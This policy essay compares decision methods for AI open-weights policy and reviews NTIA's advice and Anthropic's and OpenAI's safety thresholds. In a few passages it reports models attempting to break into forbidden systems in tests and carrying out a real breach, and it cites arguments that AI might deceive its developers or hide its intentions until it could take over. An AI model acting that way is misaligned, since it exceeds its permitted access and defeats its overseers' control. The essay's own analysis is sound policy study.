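The choice of limit remains a value judgement. Regulators often copy limits from other industries, but these differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators use two limits. British nuclear rules treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below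 one in a million. In many industries with two limits, companies must reduce any risk in between until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. This rule avoids a sudden jump from forbidden to permitted, but critics call it vague.

### Multi-criteria scoring

People use multi-criteria scoring when they don't want to convert every effect into one unit. They list the criteria they care about, score each policy on each criterion, give the criteria weights that add up to 100%, and rank the policies by their weighted average scores.

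The scores can come from the losses in the example. On each criterion, the best policy gets 100, the worst gets 0, and staged release gets a proportional score based on where its loss falls between theirs.

| Criterion | Restrict | Open | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting harm from misuse | 100 | 0 | 69 |
| Limiting harm from abused power | 0 | 100 | 58 |
| Keeping ordinary benefits | 0 | 100 | 33 |

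The weights can make any of the three policies win:

| Weights for misuse, power and benefits | Restrict | Open | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33 | 67 | 53 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 50 | 50 | 59 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 70 | 30 | 63 |

The policies differ by 80 units in harm from misuse and by only 15 in ordinary benefits, but scoring scales both differences to 100 points. With equal weights, losing 15 units of benefit counts as much as 80 more units of harm, so equal weights aren't neutral. People who choose weights therefore need to see the size of the difference behind each score.

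Weights can also conceal judgments about probability. The scores don't reflect how likely each future is, so anyone who thinks severe misuse is improbable has to give it less weight. Weights of about 31%, 23% and 46% would rank the policies in the same order as the first cost-benefit calculation. But a reader couldn't tell from the 31% alone whether the person who chose it thought misuse was unlikely or not very bad.

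The method is still useful for showing people where they disagree. Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management used it in the years up to 2006 to compare ways of dealing with nuclear waste. Specialists scored the options, and the committee considered the results alongside the views of public panels. It recommended burying the waste deep underground and storing it securely in the meantime. In 2025 the government was still looking for a site.

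### Robust decision making

Cost-benefit analysis usually starts with a prediction and looks for the best policy if the prediction is right. Robust decision making starts with a policy and looks for the conditions under which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps, which the participants repeat until they settle on a policy:

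1. Officials and others affected define their goals, the options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how each option would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for the combinations of conditions that make an option fail.
4. The participants change the options to deal with those failures, or decide whether avoiding them is worth the cost.

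As a very small example of the second and third steps, the table gives the expected losses from restriction, open release and staged release, in that order, for nine pairs of probabilities.

| Chance of misuse | 10% chance of abused power | 20% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 / 13 / 18 | 30.5 / 16 / 22.5 | 38 / 19 / 27 |
| 20% | 23.5 / 23 / 21.5 | 31 / 26 / 26 | 38.5 / 29 / 30.5 |
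| 30% | 24 / 33 / 25 | 31.5 / 36 / 29.5 | 39 / 39 / 34 |

Suppose a policy fails if its expected loss is more than 6 above that of the best available policy. Restriction fails in four of the nine cases, while open release and staged release fail in two each. Open release fails when the chance of misuse is 30% and the chance of abused power is 20% or less. Staged release fails when the chance of misuse is 10% and the chance of abused power is 20% or more. The officials can then focus on whether either of those combinations is realistic, or look for a version of staged release that does more to limit power.

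Counting the failures can mislead, because the count depends on which futures the analysts include. If they added a row for a 40% chance of misuse, open release would fail in five of twelve cases, while staged release would still fail in only two. This wouldn't be new evidence against open release, since adding a row doesn't make a 40% chance more likely. The method also can't test futures that the computer model can't represent.

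Outside AI, governments have used the method for real decisions. RAND, where Lempert and colleagues work, helped a Californian water agency examine its plan for the years to 2030, in which the agency had ignored climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than originally estimated. They varied six uncertain factors, but costs were high only when three conditions occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less rain reached underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water unusually severely. If the agency checked the plan every five years and corrected any shortfall, a simple form of adaptive pathway, the number of expensive futures fell to about 30. The agency chose a plan that also expanded water recycling and storage, which reduced the number to 25.

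In the other case, Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew a programme that supported terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 assumptions and found that the chance of a very large attack and the amount Congress would pay the uninsured mattered most. With almost any other assumption about those payments, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the programme. Both accounts come from people who developed the method, but the cases show how it can expose an assumption that determines the answer.

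For AI policy, such methods seem only to have been proposed. Mengesha recommends robust decision making for leading developers' safety policies. He thinks these policies control individual releases well but prepare poorly for crises that involve several organisations. He suggests that companies and governments that can't agree on how likely a disaster is could still tell one another how they would respond to it. He proposes a public registry to collect those plans, but it doesn't exist yet. He doesn't run a model to compare policies.

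Other AI scenarios follow one or a few stories at a time. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, tells a detailed story of how AI might develop, and players of the strategy game *Intelligence Rising* take the roles of governments and companies. Such exercises help people imagine events they might have overlooked, but they don't test a policy across thousands of possible futures.

An analyst could start with uncertainties that researchers have already identified in the dispute over open weights, such as how many months open models trail closed ones, how many misusers switch to another model, and how likely a restriction is to become permanent. There is some data on the first but almost none on the other two, so the analyst could use a decision model to find which uncertainty matters most, but not which values are correct.

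### Who sets the weights

All of these methods require someone to decide what matters and how much. In the robust decision making example, the water agency chose the 20% limit that separated success from failure. Cost-benefit analysts have to price a human life, and a regulator who sets a threshold has to decide how many deaths are tolerable. AI companies already make such judgements whenever they release a model, though they rarely publish the numbers.

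Companies are poorly placed to decide alone how much weight each danger gets, because they profit from release and might gain power from restriction. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. This is reasonable for misuse, since a regulator can answer to a legislature and doesn't sell models. But a government might abuse the power that restriction gives it, so it also has an interest in giving that danger a low weight. A legislature could assign the decision to a body that neither the government nor the companies control.

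Experts can help more with probabilities than with weights. A security researcher knows better than most people how likely an attack is, but has no special authority to say how much political freedom is worth giving up to prevent it. Experts could estimate the chances and describe the consequences, while representatives of the public judge how bad those consequences would be. Experts can still influence that judgement by what they include. In the example, an expert who left out the column for abused power would make restriction look better before anyone had chosen a weight.

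In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) recommends that experts, officials and the public look for solutions together, with analysis informing their discussion but not dictating its result. Participants can change their goals after seeing what they would give up under each policy. This takes longer than a survey, but someone who says that safety matters most may think again on learning that the policy that protects best against misuse also leads to the greatest loss if someone abuses power.

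Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen largely by lot, have a mixed record. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The 150 citizens in France's climate convention made 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them, and members later rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. In both countries, ordinary people produced detailed recommendations on a difficult subject, but the effect of those recommendations depended on what the authorities did next.

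In trials such as Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, companies asked people how chatbots should behave. They didn't ask anyone to weigh misuse against concentrated power, and they kept the final say. A panel on open weights would also need evidence that governments want to keep secret, such as details of how a model helps with an attack, so it might have to rely on a summary from officials who favour one side.

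A panel would also be too slow to consider each release separately. The French convention took about nine months, longer than open models have recently needed to catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks. A panel could instead decide in advance how to weigh competing goals and what limits to set, such as how likely severe misuse must be to justify restriction. A regulator would then apply these rules to each new model. It would have to publish its estimates so that outsiders could check whether a decision followed from the panel's values or from a probability chosen to justify it.

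## Methods for deciding the order of measures

After choosing its safety measures, a government has to decide which to start first. If it restricts model weights a year before it appoints anyone to hear appeals, developers can deny access to critics and competitors during that year, and nobody can overrule them.

### Five ordering rules

Writers on AI policy and on planning in general recommend starting early on whatever takes longest. Engineers call the longest chain of dependent tasks in a project its critical path, because a delay anywhere on it delays the whole project. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this idea to AI that improves itself. The framework sets two thresholds for each kind of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the security needed for Critical self-improvement by the time a model reaches High.

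Prerequisites should also come first. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, suggested that companies first spend a year or two trying out safety tests voluntarily. Outside audits and industry standards would follow, and governments would then turn the practices that had worked into law. This order avoids a law that requires tests nobody knows how to run. But going step by step takes time, and Karnofsky warned that AI might become extremely dangerous before if-then commitments were well developed.

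Steps that help in every plausible future can start before anyone knows which future is coming. Karnofsky's example is protecting model weights from theft, which guards against many dangers, perhaps including some that nobody has thought of. Xavier wants public bodies to design rules that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Such steps can still have side effects. For instance, tighter security also helps a leading developer keep its lead.

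Governments and developers should delay steps they can't undo if they expect to learn something in the meantime. This applies to publishing weights and to restrictions that might become permanent. Paz concludes that a rule's timing matters as much as its content.

Finally, emergency powers need a review or an end date. A review only requires officials to reconsider a power, while a power with an end date lapses unless legislators vote to keep it. That vote may still be a weak check. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act with 16 surveillance provisions due to expire in 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

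These rules can conflict. A licensing agency takes years to build, which is a reason to start now, but it may be hard to abolish, which is a reason to wait. A government can often hire testers and draft the law early, then wait for better evidence before deciding whether to bring the licensing power into force.

### A scheduling example

Suppose a closed model gains the ability to break into hospital networks in month 0. Open models match it 4 months later, and hospitals need 6 months to repair their software. To finish before anyone can download the ability, the hospitals have to start 2 months before the closed model has it:

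Latest start = time for open models to catch up − time to repair = 4 − 6 = −2

| What prompts the repair | Start | Finish | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast | Month −2 | Month 4 | 0 |
| A test of the closed model | Month 0 | Month 6 | 2 |
| The release of an equal open model | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 |

A trigger is an observation agreed in advance that starts, tightens, loosens or ends a measure. In this example, a trigger based on a model demonstrating the ability comes too late, even if the hospitals react the same day. A two-month delay in open release would give the hospitals enough time, but only if every developer able to publish such a model followed it. Otherwise the hospitals have to act on a forecast of when a model will have the ability.

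In practice, a trigger has to give more than two months' warning, because testing and deciding take time. If developers test for the ability every two months and officials need one month to respond, the hospitals could lose another three months, so the forecast would have to come five months ahead.

Much of the work of repairing flaws can start before a model exists that can find them, because it doesn't depend on the particular flaws. Say the hospitals need 3 months to list their machines, replace equipment that no longer receives updates and train staff, and another 3 months to find and repair individual flaws. They can do the general work from month −2 to month 1, then find and repair individual flaws from month 1 to month 4, while the closed model is available to help.

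Forecasts can be wrong, so early work may be wasted. Suppose the repairs cost 5 and each month of exposure costs 10. Starting early costs 5 whether or not the ability appears. Waiting for a demonstration costs nothing if the ability never appears, but 25 if it does (5 for the repairs and 20 for two months of exposure). Starting early is cheaper whenever the chance that the ability will appear is above 20%, so hospitals don't need a confident forecast to justify it.

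### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. In Karnofsky's main example, the model could guide someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, with perhaps more than a 10% chance of success. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stopped determined people from getting this advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them.

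Nobody can test this directly, since that would mean asking volunteers to make a weapon. Researchers could instead ask them to work with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. They could also have a human expert play a future AI adviser, to learn which steps advice helps with most. Most developers use quicker tests, such as questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may still be unable to help much in a laboratory, so passing is better treated as a reason for harder tests than as proof of danger. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, with protections starting when tests suggest that the ability is near. In the hospital example, the buffer would have to last at least two months.

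Such commitments are attractive because people can agree on them while disagreeing about when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects it next year would expect protection soon, and someone who expects it never to arrive gives up little beyond the cost of testing. For open weights, a developer could commit to not publishing the weights of a model with the dangerous ability. Karnofsky leaves open whether this is wise, because some risks may justify stronger safeguards on closed models without justifying withholding a model's weights.

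Proposals differ on how automatic a trigger should be. Xavier wants stricter access controls or suspension to start automatically once a warning sign appears. Kolt and colleagues see advantages in broader standards that leave regulators some discretion, since nobody can list every danger in advance. They also suggest acting on interim test results before the final ones arrive. An automatic trigger is safer for a short, reversible step, such as holding back a release for 60 days of testing, because a company or minister can't set it aside under pressure. A permanent restriction needs judgement and a chance for the people affected to object.

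Developers may also find ways to avoid the trigger. Paz warns that companies learn to design around regulatory categories, for example by splitting a system into parts that each stay below a threshold. A trigger that uses several kinds of evidence is harder to avoid this way.

If-then commitments are less suitable for addressing power concentration. Karnofsky says they work best against a small number of sudden catastrophes, and less well against harms that build up through many smaller events. No test of a model will show when a supplier has become too powerful. A government that relied only on tests of dangerous abilities would therefore have many triggers for tightening control and none for loosening it.

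### NTIA's advice to monitor first

In its July 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered whether to restrict the publication of model weights, promote it, or monitor the risks while preparing to act. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. An early ban would also have made it harder for researchers to gather that evidence.

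NTIA recommended collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds, and acting if the added risk of open models substantially outweighs the added benefit. For each danger, officials would choose warning signs, a threshold for each sign and a list of possible responses. Closed models would provide early warning, since open ones tend to gain the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and said restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open model.

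In an appendix, NTIA shows how this might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. If making the weapon takes a doctorate and the suppliers are heavily regulated, the government would do nothing. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make it with materials that are legally unrestricted, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. The example is only an illustration, but it shows why monitoring models isn't enough by itself, since a new rule on suppliers can make the same model less dangerous.

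Events in 2026 tested the plan. In April, Mythos Preview showed what open models might soon be able to do, and GLM-5.3 came close to matching it in August, which left about four months to prepare. In that time, officials restricted two American companies' closed models and considered bans on Chinese open ones, but they had no finished public standard that tied a test result to a response. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 only after people could download it. The government had carried out part of the plan's first step but had not completed the second. Better thresholds might not have stopped the release, since GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, is a Chinese company, and NTIA had warned that restrictions depend heavily on international agreement. But with such thresholds, hospitals and utilities could have known in April to start repairs.

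### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A trigger is useful only if people follow it even when doing so is against their interests. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development or deployment if its protections weren't ready. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

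Karnofsky had expected something like this and suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a rival that ignored the commitments was close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's new condition appears broader, because it depends on the size of the company's lead and not on whether the rival is careless. If three developers are a month apart and all adopt the same condition, none has to pause, even though their race may be what makes a pause necessary.

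There is a case for Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge. A pause by one company may achieve little if others continue, and a promise that the company doesn't expect to keep could mislead regulators. Anthropic still postponed the main training of its next model after dropping the pledge. But outsiders can no longer predict when the company will pause, and predictability was the main reason for making the commitment in advance.

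The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes asking what thresholds people would have set several years earlier, to check whether today's have loosened as models approached them. Its author thinks a list from 2020 might have demanded a pause once an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developer's goals, and that models have now done or nearly done everything on such a list. The exercise is a useful reminder that expectations change, but it doesn't prove developers should pause now. An author who already knows what models have done can choose the list to fit, and people in 2020 might have chosen bad thresholds.

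### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide what this rule meant for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI described its decisions in three 2026 posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*.

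| Date | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and was still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber functions limited to a group of testers |

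The threshold affected what the company did. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that such monitoring added about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also interrupt users' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

It is harder to decide whether OpenAI followed its own rule, which required a halt only until the standards existed. The company never stopped all work on Astra, but in its defence, it was already applying stricter standards by 7 August. However, the 2025 framework hadn't set out what those standards should be. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, which gave it about six months to write them before Astra. Instead, it finished them when it already had a valuable model that depended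 on them, and its own leaders decided whether they were good enough.

OpenAI's tests suggest that the work improved the model. In simulations based on the Hugging Face breach, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. When tested with attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These are the company's own figures, and a model may behave differently outside a test.

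Models can also cause damage without reaching a threshold. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not reached Critical, the level that would have required a halt, since Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical and it took no part in the breach. The two-week training pause followed that incident, and OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach beyond its current framework. A good set of triggers should therefore include incidents and near misses as well as test scores.

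### Dynamic adaptive policy pathways

Most if-then commitments deal with one decision. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, developed a way to plan a whole sequence, which they illustrated with water management in the Dutch part of the Rhine delta. It uses four ideas:

- An action is a measure that works under some conditions, such as a dyke of a certain height.
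- A tipping point is the condition at which an action no longer meets its goal, such as a sea level too high for the dyke.
- A signpost is information that people track to see how close the tipping point is.
- A transfer is a move from one action to another, such as from raising the dyke to building a storm barrier.

Planners draw the actions as lines on a diagram like a metro map, with stations where they can transfer from one action to another. They can then see which first steps keep many later options open and which leave none. Computer methods such as robust decision making can help find the tipping points.

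A tipping point is a condition, not a date, so planners don't need to know when it will arrive. Suppose a dyke is safe until the sea has risen by 40 centimetres, the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, and a barrier takes 15 years to build. The trigger for starting construction is then a rise of 25 centimetres. If the sea starts to rise faster, the trigger has to be lower.

Officials have used and revised such a plan for London's flood defences. Britain's Environment Agency planned for several possible rates of sea-level rise in the Thames estuary and reviews the plan as it gathers evidence. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising some of the defences from 2065 to 2050. AI policymakers would have to make comparable changes within months, with much poorer measurements.

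### A possible pathway for open weights

The table outlines an invented example of a pathway for a model with a dangerous new ability, such as attacking hospital networks. A government would need to set precise values for each tipping point.

| Current policy | Signposts | Tipping point | Transfer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release with monitoring | Forecasts, tests of closed models, repair times | Repairs would take longer than open models need to catch up | Staged release |
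| Staged release | Progress of repairs | Repairs are finished | Open release |
| Staged release | Leaks and foreign releases | Anyone can download an equal model | Defence first |
| Staged release | Progress of repairs | Repairs can't be finished before the planned public release | Hosted access for up to 12 months |
| Hosted access | Refusals, prices and sudden withdrawals of service | Customers can't get unfair decisions overturned | Hosting by several independent operators |
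| Hosted access | The calendar | 12 months pass without a vote to renew | Staged release |

Under the defence-first policy, the government stops trying to withhold the ability and works on repairs, backup systems and tools for defenders instead. It cannot switch back to restriction, because people already have the weights. The next dangerous ability would start in the first row.

In 2026, the pathway would have called for staged release by April at the latest, when Mythos Preview appeared, and for putting defence first in August, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3. An American government could have imposed staged release only on companies within its reach, but it could have put defence first without anyone's permission.

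A transfer from one policy to another has to be prepared in advance. If a vetting programme takes six months to set up, the government has to begin six months before it needs staged release. An appeals body has to exist before hosted access begins, or nobody will record the unfair refusals that are supposed to end that policy. The people who watch for signposts also need access to the relevant information. A developer that keeps its strongest model secret can hide an important warning, which is one reason to have external evaluators work inside the company.

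Choosing how sensitive to make each signpost is difficult. Restricting access after every rise in a test score will burden developers and users with many false alarms, but waiting for a successful attack will usually leave the warning too late for repairs. A government can reduce this problem by responding to early signs with less burdensome measures, such as further tests, and keeping more burdensome ones for strong evidence. It should also publish the signposts, since officials who enjoy their power over access may otherwise overlook evidence that they should give it up.

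### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked in August 2026 when people worried about AI should spend their political influence. He is neutral on open weights and doubts that they can last, but he thinks campaigning for a ban now would be a mistake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People resist paying to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, but demand strong action after the first serious incident.
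2. Advocates should therefore press for early action only against dangers where waiting for that incident would be too late.
3. A takeover by superintelligent AI is such a danger, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win, and preparing for it could take years of research.
4. Criminal use of open weights is not, because hacking and biological attacks would get worse in steps, and the government would act long before the worst ones.
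5. Supporters of open weights are strong and committed, so a campaign against them would use up advocates' influence and still fail.
6. Advocates should therefore say honestly what they expect, save their influence, and let visible incidents drive policy on open weights.

Alexander also thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong, because the freedom they want to protect is valuable. He would still support good policies that happened to hurt open models, as long as advocates admitted the damage.

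His argument holds only if warnings come before the worst harm. For hacking, they probably will, since attacks are common and many become public. But people may not recognise a warning as evidence about open weights, because investigators may never learn which downloaded model an attacker used.

Biological attacks are harder to predict. Alexander points out that most attempts fail, and that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack would kill a few people and alarm the government. The strongest counterargument, which he also gives, is that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there may be no attempts between those two stages.

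Suppose AI takes a year to go from the weaker ability to the stronger one. If attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, there is about a 61% chance that the year will pass without one. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If it raised the rate to two a year, the chance of a year without warning would fall to about 14%. But if AI then made the same progress in three months instead of a year, the chance of no warning would be about 61% again. Alexander also replies that damage from hacking would alert governments anyway. That might lead them to restrict open weights, but it wouldn't prepare hospitals for an epidemic.

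Governments also have to respond in time. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals by using a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already fixed. Many organisations still hadn't protected themselves about six weeks later, despite this very visible warning, when NotPetya used the same flaw, along with stolen passwords, and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion.

Kolt and colleagues explain that a short delay can do great harm when an attack spreads from one system to another, because the damage can multiply while the cost of precautions often grows steadily. Suppose an attack does 1 unit of damage in its first week and the weekly damage then doubles, while precautions cost 10 units a week. After five weeks, the damage totals 31 and the precautions would have cost 50, so waiting looks sensible. After eight weeks, the damage totals 255 and the precautions would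 have cost 80. Alexander's advice is therefore safest for attacks that stay small and separate and most dangerous for attacks that spread by themselves.

He cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of how people react to incidents. By the end of September, however, the main federal response was a voluntary accord. This suggests that a visible incident won't always lead to strong action, though the breach is a weak test because it hurt few people and involved closed models.

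A proportionate response is even less certain. Alexander expects panic and a general ban. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and the June order against Anthropic concerned an ability that weaker models apparently shared. Anyone who values open weights has reason to fear a policy that officials write in the week after a disaster. Advocates on both sides could reduce that danger by drafting a narrow rule now, with a clear threshold, an appeals process and an end date. Drafting a rule takes much less political influence than trying to pass it.

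Letting incidents drive policy also favours restriction in the long run, because a cyberattack on a hospital makes the news, while a supplier's gradual gain in power over its customers may never produce an event that alarms the public. By Alexander's own test, power concentration may deserve early political effort, because there may be no incident to wait for.
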